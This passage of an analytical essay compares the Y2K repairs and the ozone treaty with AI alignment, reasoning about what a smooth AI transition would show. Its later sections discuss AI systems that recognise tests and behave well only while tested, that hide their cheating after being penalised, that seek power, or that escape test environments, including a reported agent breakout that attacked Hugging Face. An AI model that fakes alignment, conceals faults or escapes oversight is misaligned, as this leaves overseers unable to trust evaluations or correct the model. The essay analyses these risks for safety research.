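Quiet outcomes in unprepared countries would be strong evidence that the problem was easy if those countries had really been unprotected. With the earlier numbers, one such outcome lowers the credence that the problem was hard from 50 to 5 per cent. But repairs made elsewhere may have protected these countries too. Suppose that, if the problem was hard, there is a 60 per cent chance that other people's repairs made the country as safe as it would have been with an easy problem. The probability of a quiet outcome given a hard problem is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 1.6, so the quiet outcome lowers the credence only to 38 per cent.

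Adding more countries doesn't necessarily help, because a single explanation may cover them all. If the same software updates protected either all of ten such countries or none of them, ten quiet New Years would lower the credence to 37.5 per cent, hardly further than one did.

The sceptics' case is stronger if each group needs its own explanation. If each of three groups has an independent 60 per cent chance of protection, the credence falls to 19 per cent. Defenders of the Y2K repairs do rely on several explanations, such as packaged updates for small American firms and low dependence on computers in Bulgaria, and each additional one makes their whole account less probable. Italy adds the least to the sceptics' case because its substantial late spending is documented rather than assumed.

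### The ozone layer: a counterfactual that scientists could compute

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits. The largest ozone losses that scientists had predicted did not occur.

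This is the same position as after Y2K. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) asked whether up-to-date models would predict those losses. They simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody had given the warning of 1974 and production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year, a cautious rate given that CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17 per cent a year until 1974. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Around noon in a northern midsummer, skin that now begins to burn in about 15 minutes would have begun to burn in about five.

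The procedure matches the three steps Pearl gives for any counterfactual, which are to update the model with what actually happened, change the one thing in question, and calculate the result. The answer is believable because scientists could check the first step. With real emissions, the model reproduced past measurements of ozone and chlorine well, although its ozone values were slightly high. A simpler model, built differently, also gave similar ozone losses.

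The calculation has limits. Newman and colleagues fixed the sea temperatures in advance, so the simulated oceans didn't respond to the warming that the extra CFCs would have caused. They also left out the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. A more fundamental objection is to the scenario, in which emissions keep growing until the middle of the century with no policy response. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues think this unlikely, because the evidence of damage would have mounted.

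They therefore modelled years that had already passed, using the actual weather up to 2013. One run used real emissions, and the other assumed that without the treaty emissions would have grown by 3 per cent a year from 1987. In the cold winter of 2010–11, satellites recorded a minimum of about 230 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, above the Arctic, and the run with real emissions closely matched this. In the run without the treaty, the minimum fell below 120, far under the threshold of 220 that defines an ozone hole. The Antarctic hole would also have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013. These results are more secure than the figures for 2065 because they depend on only a couple of decades of assumed growth.

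Later studies extend the calculation to plants and climate. Lab Online's *CFC ban gave Earth a chance against global warming* reports that without the ban, CFCs would have added 1.7°C of warming directly by 2100, and another 0.8°C because damaged vegetation would have absorbed less carbon dioxide. These estimates depend on more assumptions than the earlier calculation, including the same unchecked growth in CFCs.

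This method suits ozone because the chemistry is the same everywhere and scientists can measure the chlorine. The weather also provided something close to a random trial, since nobody chose which winters would be cold. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, cold Arctic winters such as 1994–95 destroyed about 35 per cent of the ozone overhead, while warm ones destroyed almost none. Y2K has no such regularity, so a model of it would have to represent millions of different programs, the connections between them, and what staff did when a program stopped.

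The objection about policy responses also applies to Y2K. "Nobody acted" has to mean that people would have started repairs only on the day their systems failed, so the unmitigated harm depends on how quickly they could have recovered. Even for ozone, the modelling measures only the harm, not how little effort would have been enough to replace CFCs.

### What the evidence supports for Y2K

The logs and clock tests are the main evidence for large date-dependent systems, such as those of banks, benefit agencies and card networks, which have no comparison group. A fault can be real in a British missile system whether or not Italian billing software runs smoothly. The fact that countries that had done almost nothing were unaffected is therefore not enough to support Quiggin's 2005 conclusion that there was no reason to believe the stories about tests. The best-documented faults also don't depend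 on rumour.

It is much less clear whether individual failures would have combined into something larger. Thomas gives two reasons why no chain of failures occurred: the largest companies had repaired the systems that linked their supply chains, and systems depended on one another less than people had feared. If the repairs were the main reason, the harm without them could have been very large, whereas if it was the weaker dependence, most of the damage would have stayed local anyway. He doesn't say how much each contributed, and the quiet New Year is consistent with either explanation.

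Recovery time would have varied with the kind of work. A software engineer who commented anonymously on Quiggin's blog said his team had found date faults affecting laboratories that served millions of patients in Queensland. An anonymous comment is poor evidence that the faults existed, but whether or not they did, a laboratory that stops for two days can't simply catch up afterwards, as an accounts department can, because blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent.

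The comparison groups for small users are large, and the result is consistent. Most small users would have suffered little by waiting, given that their banks and suppliers had done the repairs. Even the official American review, which called the repair programme a success, accepted fix on failure for small businesses, according to the same blog. It is harder to say what would have happened to a shop if nobody had acted, because its card terminal and its bank would have been at risk too.

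| Sense of difficulty | Large date-dependent systems | Small users |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated harm | Serious for many organisations; the national total is unknown | Slight for most, if their banks and suppliers had done the repairs |
| Required effort | Substantial, mostly searching and testing, but no more than they spent | Little beyond updates and occasional repairs |
| Spent effort | Very large, and known roughly from budgets | From nothing to needless replacement |

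In this table, only the upper limit on the effort required for large systems comes from the quiet outcome. The information on effort spent comes from accounts and surveys, and the rest comes from tests and comparisons.

### Which conclusions survive a different starting point

Some of these conclusions should persuade almost anyone. Suppose the documented test failures are 50 times as probable if large systems contained faults that would have stopped them as if they didn't. A sceptic who initially gave such faults a 10 per cent probability would raise it to 85 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent would reach 98 per cent. The figure of 50 is a guess, but the ratio would have to be very small to leave the sceptic doubtful.

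The comparison groups are weaker evidence. The three groups with separate explanations gave a combined ratio of about 4 in favour of "easy". That lowers a 50 per cent credence in "hard" to 19 per cent, but a 90 per cent credence only to 68 per cent, so two reasonable people could look at the same unprepared countries and still disagree.

We can often decide what to do without knowing how likely a failure is. The small shop in the earlier example should wait even if its systems are certain to fail, and the bank should repair its software even if a failure is fairly unlikely. *A precautionary tale* (2002) describes the Y2K effort as an example of the precautionary principle, the idea of acting against a possible danger before science has established how great it is. That reasoning justifies the bank's repairs without settling who was right about the danger, but it doesn't justify repairs at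 the shop.

The dispute about whether there would have been a national disaster without repairs is the one that the evidence hardly helps to settle. No heavily computerised country went without repairs, so nobody has seen what happens when thousands of unrepaired organisations fail in the same week, and no existing model can substitute for that experience. Someone who gave disaster a 10 per cent chance before the New Year has little reason to be far from 10 per cent now, and the same is true of someone who gave it 60 per cent.

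## How far does the comparison with AI alignment hold?

People who compare AI with the year 2000 problem draw opposite lessons from it, mostly because they disagree about what happened in 2000.

### Who makes the comparison

Some writers on AI cite Y2K as a panic. In June 2023 a reader from Coventry told the Guardian that talk of an existential threat from AI felt "a bit like the Y2K panic". Hyde, in *The existential threat from AI*, describes a playbook in which people first establish an overblown danger and then sell the solution, at a serious cost in research and consultancy fees. In May 2023 the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Hype about AI is overblown* referred to "the hysteria over the Y2K bug". Noll (2026), in *Do I Worry about AI?*, lists the Y2K crisis with virtual reality and the metaverse among things that were supposed to change everything. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on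 Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real but says fear of it set off a spending frenzy, and that corporations now profit from anxiety about AI in the same way.

Hyde has a point about the sellers, but even by IDC's estimate of the waste, about three-quarters of Y2K spending was necessary. A seller's motive is therefore weak evidence about whether the buyer needed the product.

A post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, uses Y2K for the opposite purpose. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, by a specialist in programming tools, presents the repairs as humanity coordinating in time to avoid a catastrophe, and contrasts them with the response to COVID-19. Its evidence comes almost entirely from Thomas, including weak cases such as the Swedish reactor. It also assumes that a catastrophe was coming, which is the point in dispute.

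The post is more useful on why the repairs worked, and it and the discussion beneath it give several reasons. The fault didn't adapt, so no new variant could bring the trouble back after a bank sent its consultants home. The work had a definite end. Anyone could change the date on their own system and see what would happen if they did nothing. One commenter thought this must have been the decisive factor. Another pointed out that firms had about three years to budget and hire, whereas governments had about three weeks in March 2020.

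Alignment has few of these advantages, so the more they explain why the Y2K repairs succeeded, the less reason that success gives for optimism about AI.

Other writers discuss how the quiet New Year affected later warnings. The columnist Peggy Noonan passes on an acquaintance's theory that this century has been a "reverse Y2K". According to the theory, computers did their damage after 2000, through things like addictive social media, and few people worried because 2000 had turned out all right. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, Noonan wants people to treat AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". This implies that Y2K wasn't real, which concedes more to the sceptics than the evidence requires. Selfridge (2026), in *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, applies the preparedness paradox to AI in advance. He says that if people prevent the harms of AI, the warnings may look hysterical,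 but that won't prove the harms were imaginary. He is right, though someone whose warning had been wrong could use the same defence. He is also a security director at an IT company, CGI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

Loeb makes the most modest use of the comparison. He says we can't learn from Y2K whether AI will end the world, but we can learn how societies come to depend on systems they hardly notice. In 1998 a US presidential directive warned that automated and interlinked infrastructure was creating "new vulnerabilities". Banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry are now building AI into that infrastructure, so people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it anyway. This argument holds whether or not Y2K would have been a disaster. However, it is about ordinary breakdowns and only partly about alignment.

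### The software flaws of 2026

The closest parallel to Y2K in 2026 is the discovery of flaws in ordinary software by AI models. In April Anthropic, an AI company, announced that its model Mythos had found thousands of them, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, finding that bug and several dozen other issues took two days and about $20,000 of computing. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and worked with about 50 organisations on repairs. In tportal's *Preopasan za javnost?*, a Croatian news report, experts warn of an "AI version of the Y2K problem", in which a tool built for defence could cause a digital collapse in the wrong hands.

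In November, Microsoft's monthly release fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Much of this repair work, such as searching old code and testing each fix, would be familiar to a Y2K programmer. Some of the code is even in the same language, COBOL. Lee (2026) notes in *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down* that tax collection and Social Security payments in the United States still depend on it.

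The numbers also don't show how much of the patching was necessary. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. Yet Lee says that more than half of the year's vulnerabilities were graded severe or critical. That gap resembles the one between Action 2000's failure rates and what Kraft found in its factories. Attackers may have left many flaws alone because somebody had already patched them, and some attacks go unnoticed, so we can't work out from the 1.4 per cent how many flaws would have done damage if left open.

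Patches can do damage too, as Y2K repairs did. After a run of outages in November, the US director of national intelligence blamed a software patch for the failure of the National Security Agency's classified network. The role of patches in other outages is less clear. The Transportation Department traced its air traffic problem to a router that a contractor's project had introduced, and Microsoft cited a software defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity. Experts told The Straits Times that hurried patching was probably a major factor overall, but the published explanations don't establish that for most of the outages.

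The comparison does not hold where attackers are involved. A security flaw becomes more dangerous when an attacker finds it, whereas a date fault would have struck at the same moment whether or not anyone knew about it. Engineers must therefore choose between a quick patch that might fail and a tested one that might come too late, and they have no date after which they can stop. These points also concern faults that AI finds in other software, so they provide little evidence about whether the AI systems themselves will do what people intend.

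### Six differences

Alignment differs from the Year 2000 problem in at least six ways. Some affect how hard the problem is, and some affect how well anyone could judge its difficulty afterwards.

| | Year 2000 problem | Alignment | Harder to solve? | Harder to judge afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Known | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | 1 January 2000 | None | Unclear | Yes |
| Repair | Known methods | Unfinished methods | Yes | Somewhat easier |
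| Test | Move the clock forward | A model may recognise the test | Yes | Yes |
| Failures | Mostly local and reversible | Possibly irreversible | Yes | Yes |
| System | Passive | May pursue goals | Yes | Yes, if it can hide faults |

British standards writers could describe a compliant date system in four short rules. Nobody can yet give such a simple description of an AI system that pursues what its users intend, and researchers disagree about which faults to expect in more capable models, so engineers can't just list the faults and work through them. The disagreement would continue even if alignment went well. After 2000, people argued about how many date faults there had been and how much they mattered, but they could usually agree on whether a particular failure was a date fault. With AI, they may not agree on whether a particular failure was misalignment, because some may attribute it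 to a programming error or a careless instruction instead.

AI alignment has no fixed deadline, which could help or hurt. Alignment researchers might get an extra year if they need it, which late Y2K projects could not. But the Y2K date gave auditors and boards a reason to act, and without one an AI developer can always put off the work while a competitor moves ahead. The lack of a date more clearly makes forecasts harder to judge afterwards. Quiggin and the officials who disagreed with him could say what they expected on 1 January 2000 and check those forecasts within days. A person who expects a catastrophe from AI can keep saying that it hasn't happened yet. Some Y2K failures did emerge later, such as those at the Sheffield laboratory and in windowed programs in 2020, but nobody had to wait for them before judging the main forecasts.

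Unfinished repair methods make alignment harder, but they also make a good outcome more informative, as doubts about the Y2K repairs did. In the earlier example, the methods had an 85 per cent chance of working on a hard problem, and a good outcome lowered the credence that the problem was hard from 50 per cent to 46. If the methods had only a 30 per cent chance, a good outcome would lower it to 23 per cent. This helps only if people agree afterwards on how unreliable the methods were, because someone who thought them excellent all along would learn much less.

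Testing is probably where alignment compares worst with Y2K, because an AI system might be able to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of faulty systems and passes every sound one. An observer who thinks a system is 50 per cent likely to be faulty will lower that estimate to 9 per cent when it passes. If half of the faulty systems can detect the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 45 per cent of them, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 35 per cent. A failed test is as informative as before, because sound systems still never fail it. So engineers could still learn from the faults they find, but they would have much less reason to trust a clean record. The case for Y2K's seriousness relies heavily on clock tests, and its sceptics rely on tests such as Kraft's that found little. Both sides would have weaker evidence if a factory controller could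 tell that someone had changed its clock.

The possibility that an AI failure would be irreversible rules out fix on failure, which was reasonable for most small computer users in 1999. It also leaves later observers with less evidence. Thousands of small date faults showed roughly how bad such faults were and how long they took to fix. If serious AI failures are rare and very large, a quiet period will contain few examples from which to estimate them.

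A date fault also behaved the same way whether or not anyone was looking for it. An AI system that pursues a goal might work around a restriction that gets in the way, so a repair that works today could fail when the system becomes more capable. How far AI systems will behave like this is disputed.

### Easy problems with one attempt

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has drawn a chart of how difficult alignment might be. A problem about as hard as inventing the steam engine is near the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, says alignment is at that end if developers only have to train away behaviour that is easy to detect, and he doesn't expect them to fail in that case.

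Someone could accept that and still expect a bad result. Imagine an engineer in 1765 who has to build a steam-powered vehicle and will die if it goes wrong. The engineer can study steam pumps, which had existed since the 1690s, but a pump doesn't need brakes or steering. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did build such a vehicle in 1769, after four years of work. He neglected the brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. The mistake was embarrassing, but later builders could correct it.

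The argument is that AI developers might not get to make the correction. They might learn to detect and fix one model's faults, align it successfully, and then build a much more capable model on which the same methods fail. They could repair the methods with some tinkering, but the new model might pass the evaluations that exposed its predecessor's faults and escape from its test environment before anyone realises a repair is needed. Or the developers might know how to make the repair but skip it because it takes time and a competitor is close behind.

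A hard task that engineers can keep attempting can be safer than an easy one they can attempt only once. Suppose they get the easy task right on 60 per cent of attempts and the hard one right on 20 per cent. They then have a 40 per cent chance of failing with one attempt at the easy task, but only about a 1 per cent chance of failing in all of 20 independent attempts at the hard one.

Y2K programmers had many chances to get their fixes right, because they could test systems with the new date before it arrived and could usually repair a system after it failed. Y2K could therefore turn out well even if it required a lot of work, whereas AI alignment may turn out badly even if it requires little.

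Developers hope to reduce the risk by using AI systems they have already aligned to help align the next ones. This is more likely to work if alignment is easy, but they would first try it when a mistake matters most. The argument is much less convincing if methods that work on weaker models also work on stronger ones, because the early models would then serve as rehearsals, much like the clock tests.

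### The case for ordinary correction

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will presumably learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote this view and answer that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how a system might fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that Shah's expectation is wrong.

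A more specific objection is that small failures are a useful warning about large ones only when both have the same cause. In Y2K, the early card failures gave almost no warning about factory controllers, which couldn't fail until the date arrived.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for expecting ordinary correction to be enough. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years after the first central power station to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings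 around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand their road tests only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the companies with better safety records did better commercially, partly because regulators could revoke a licence.

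They put less weight on alignment than on limiting what any system can do. A developer can give a program only the access it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically. They also deny that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. If they are right, the engineer in 1765 is the wrong comparison, because no single AI system would be powerful enough for its first serious failure to leave no chance to try again.

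Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples weaken their case. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, partly because it used the fact that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not anticipated. Ordinary correction worked in both cases, but only after the faulty system was in use. The examples therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor only as long as failures remain local enough to be survivable.

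Slow adoption also gives no protection against harm that doesn't depend on adoption. Attackers can use a tool without going through the approval process that can take a hospital ten years. Lee reports an FBI warning about a hacking system that combined several AI models and went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Slow adoption also wouldn't prevent harm from a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Defenders have AI too, and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told The Straits Times that it was a more "valuable friend" to them than to attackers. So the events of 2026 are evidence that AI can put heavy pressure on institutions within a year, but not that the institutions will fail to cope.

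Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some of the gap. They treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a separate risk from ordinary accidents, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. They describe what they take to be the median outcome without putting probabilities on the others, so someone can accept their median and still worry about a 5 per cent chance of something irreversible. They respond to such worries that drastic measures have downsides too, and would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

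### Which parts carry over

The methods used for Y2K repairs carry over well to most uses of AI. A company that adds AI to its billing or scheduling can list the systems it can't do without, test those thoroughly, and fix the others only if they fail. Quiggin recommended something close to this in 1999. The company should also expect some repairs to break things. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how AI will spread, these methods will suit nearly every use of it.

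The reasoning in the earlier bank example also applies to the systems whose failure nobody could reverse. The bank should have acted if the chance of failure was above 2 per cent, and with a loss a hundred times larger the threshold would be 0.02 per cent. But the bank knew what its repairs would achieve, while AI developers have to rely on unfinished methods. They have to multiply the possible loss by the chance that the method will prevent it, and subtract any harm the precaution does. If the chance of success is low enough, even a very large loss won't justify a particular precaution, though it may justify research into a better one.

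Neither side's verdict on the Year 2000 problem can be carried over to AI alignment. The success of the repairs shows that firms will spend heavily to fix a fault when they can demonstrate it on their own machines, it has a known date, and auditors ask for proof. It is weak evidence about what firms will do when the fault is disputed and a competitor may gain from their caution. Italy's quiet New Year, the sceptics' best evidence, shows how little repair some computer systems needed for a change of date, which has no bearing on how hard alignment is.

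## What would a smooth AI transition show?

After a smooth transition to advanced AI, as on 1 January 2000, people would see a good outcome that followed a great deal of work. If they agreed in advance on what counts as smooth, they could argue about the transition more usefully than people argued about Y2K.

### A definition someone could check

The transition could be dated from the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) as AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They also expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, so the ten years after AI reaches that level are a sensible period to watch.

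A transition then counts as smooth if, during those ten years, no AI system acting against the intentions of its developers and users kills a million people or takes lasting control of a major government. The figures are arbitrary, but people who set them in advance can't adjust them to suit the result. They would also have to name someone to decide when the ten years began.

This definition is deliberately narrow. If a general uses an obedient AI to seize power, that is a catastrophe but not an alignment failure, because the AI did what its user intended. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, guesses that if AI turns out badly, the result will be a "hot mess" of many smaller troubles with no single cause. That outcome could still meet the definition, so a smooth transition would not necessarily be a good one.

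### Five explanations for a quiet decade

Alignment may have been easy enough that ordinary training, testing and patching worked. If so, developers who did little safety work should have fared about as well as those who did a lot, and methods that worked on weak models should have kept working on strong ones. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects something like this. In *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes him comparing alignment with aviation safety, where engineers remove the causes of crashes one at a time without a grand theory of crashes.

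A smooth transition could also mean that researchers had solved a hard problem. In that case, someone should be able to name the methods that solved it, and similar systems trained without those methods should misbehave. It would be harder to establish that the problem had been solved if AI systems had done most of the research, as Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes they will. A reader commenting on Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* (2026) points out that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models would tend to make the same ones. If they did, everyone might accept a solution that didn't work.

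Developers or governments may also have avoided the hard version of the problem. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, worries most about training that rewards a model for getting results in the world over a long time, such as running a company. Gathering money and influence helps with almost any such task, so the training favours models that seek power. If companies had kept this training to a minimum, a decade with little trouble would be weak evidence about what happens without that restraint, and we should expect more trouble once they dropped it.

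A slower pace could have had a similar effect. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) treats research and slowing down as competing uses of the same money. After a good outcome, it might be impossible to divide the credit between them, because a slower pace also allows more time for research.

A fourth possibility is luck. A lucky decade should contain near misses, such as an escaped system that someone caught by chance. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent every year, the world would have a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a quiet decade alone rules out only a constant annual risk above about 26 per cent. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer"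 to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Ten years without a catastrophe would not be enough to show that companies had achieved this.

Finally, alignment may have failed without anyone knowing yet. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, says that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean less cheating or better concealment. If models are hiding their cheating, the number of known faults should jump whenever someone invents a new way to look for them.

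A delayed failure is even harder to find, because there may be nothing to detect beforehand, even in an honest and thorough inspection. In 2022, Nate Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly become much more general and its alignment doesn't keep up. Soares expects many of the properties that had kept the system well-behaved to break at that point.

Alexander answers Decker with a story about the same danger. Decker falls into Hell, where strong but very slow demons enslave him and beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons then plan to make about ten million copies of him and his friends and give them superhuman strength. The humans would outnumber the demons a thousand to one, and Decker's past obedience is a poor guide to what the copies would do.

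The story works because Decker has wishes of his own, which the beatings suppress but don't remove. People disagree about whether AI systems have anything comparable. Barak thinks current misalignment is "bounded", meaning a model that fails at a task still does something related to it, such as following the letter of an instruction, and doesn't secretly pursue a separate goal. He wrote this shortly before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, but he already allowed that more capable models might scheme.

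### The same reasoning with four hypotheses

An invented example shows how much an observer could learn from a quiet decade. The observer starts with equal credence in four hypotheses: alignment was easy; it was hard and effort solved it; it remains unsolved and the failure tends to stay hidden; or it remains unsolved and the failure tends to show. The last column gives the observer's credence in each hypothesis after the quiet decade, calculated with Bayes' rule.

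| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of a quiet decade | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.98 | 38% |
| Solved by effort | 25% | 0.85 | 33% |
| Unsolved but hidden | 25% | 0.70 | 27% |
| Unsolved and visible | 25% | 0.05 | 2% |

The observer can almost dismiss a visible failure, but should now consider a hidden one slightly more likely than before, because a quiet decade was a little more likely under that hypothesis than on average across all the hypotheses. "Easy" is now the most likely hypothesis, though its probability is still below one half.

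These results depend on the assumptions. Suppose the observer adds a fifth hypothesis, that people avoided the hard version, under which a quiet decade has a 0.90 chance, and gives all five equal credence. "Easy" would then end at only 28 per cent. If the observer instead keeps the original four hypotheses but gives an unsolved, visible problem an even chance of staying quiet, that hypothesis would end at 17 per cent instead of 2, and luck would be a serious explanation.

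More time helps if hidden failures tend to show up eventually. If the chance that one stays hidden fell from 0.70 to 0.35 over a longer period, and nothing else changed, the credence that such a failure exists would fall to 16 per cent. Waiting doesn't help detect a failure that depends on how capable the systems are, unless they become more capable in the meantime.

### Does "how hard alignment was" have one answer?

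Part of the difficulty looks fixed. Whether training on long tasks produces a model with goals of its own depends on how such training works, and no budget or law can change that. Chris Olah's chart of difficulty runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in mathematics. Placing alignment on this scale assumes that it has a definite difficulty. If it does, a smooth transition puts an upper limit on that difficulty, as the quiet New Year did for Y2K, provided people built the full-strength systems, didn't rely on luck, and didn't miss a hidden failure.

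There is also a good case that the difficulty depends on what people do. According to Transformer, leading researchers debated in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values. Prominent systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Developers then turned to models that start by learning from vast amounts of human writing, which teaches them a good deal about human values. Part of alignment became easier because people had built a different kind of system.

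Effort may matter as much as design. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". He wrote that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. Barak thinks that developers can reduce misalignment as models improve, and that this is "a matter of execution and investment rather than new discoveries".

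We would learn little about difficulty in this sense from a smooth transition. Suppose the world makes the effort Greenblatt wants. Someone who accepts his figure would give a good outcome a 93 per cent chance, and someone who thinks the risk is 5 per cent regardless of effort would give it 95 per cent. A good outcome can't show which of them is right, because they disagree about what would have happened with less effort.

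The two views are compatible once the question is specific enough. There can be a fixed fact about how much work one kind of system needed with the methods of a given year. Fixing a particular COBOL program, for example, took a certain amount of work in 1996 and much less in 1999. Similarly, "How hard was alignment?" has no single answer until the person asking specifies which systems and methods they mean.

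### What people expect now, and what they would have to concede

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic planned for three possibilities: existing methods might be largely sufficient for alignment, alignment might need much more research, or controlling systems much more capable than people might be impossible. The company warned that the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful systems existed. A smooth decade would therefore count heavily against the worst case only if such systems existed during it.

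Hubinger thinks current models are mostly well aligned, and that the evidence still hasn't ruled out a problem as hard as Apollo. In early 2024 he gave three separate estimates of catastrophe:

- 5 to 10 per cent from the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text
- 10 to 15 per cent from later training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character
- 20 to 25 per cent from training on long tasks in the world

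By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered the first estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent, because much larger models still behaved as predictors. He had named a mechanism, developers had tested it at scale, and the harm had not appeared. A smooth decade that included a lot of training on long tasks should lower his largest estimate in the same way.

Leike says he is more optimistic about alignment than ever. Simple changes to training have worked well, but he thinks researchers are still "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. If the same simple methods kept working long after people could no longer do that, Leike would have to concede that what he calls the hard problem was not very hard. If automated researchers found new methods that worked, he could fairly claim that the problem had been hard and his plan had solved it.

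A smooth transition could count more heavily against the pessimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and that Irving signalled strong disagreement. If today's companies built superintelligence and ten quiet years followed, Yudkowsky would have to abandon this view, call the outcome lucky, or argue that the failure was still to come. If governments had first replaced those institutions with much better ones, he would not have to retract anything. Soares has likewise denied that he is pessimistic because he thinks the problem is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He says almost nobody is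 working on its central parts.

A smooth transition would be weaker evidence against Christiano's forecasts. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover within the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A year without a takeover has a probability of 0.90 on the higher figure and 0.99 on the lower, so it would favor the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. He also thinks the chance of takeover would be about 50% if AI were built as fast and as easily as possible, but a good outcome after real caution would barely test that forecast.

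Some people think current alignment methods will be enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress. A smooth transition would be consistent with both judgements, but if thousands of other researchers had continued the work, the outcome would not show that they could safely have stopped.

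Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a more specific claim, that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. That claim could be wrong even if nothing bad happened, because a breakthrough might be the reason. Hanania (2026) argues in *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?* that the risks of new technologies, except in medicine, usually appear quickly. Cars, railways and aeroplanes killed people as soon as they were in use. That would make ten years without serious harm reassuring, but there are exceptions such as CFCs, which were in use for decades before anyone realised that they threatened the ozone layer.

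### Is survival weaker evidence than it seems?

Extinction would leave nobody to record it. Anyone who ever looks back on the transition will find that humanity survived, however dangerous it was.

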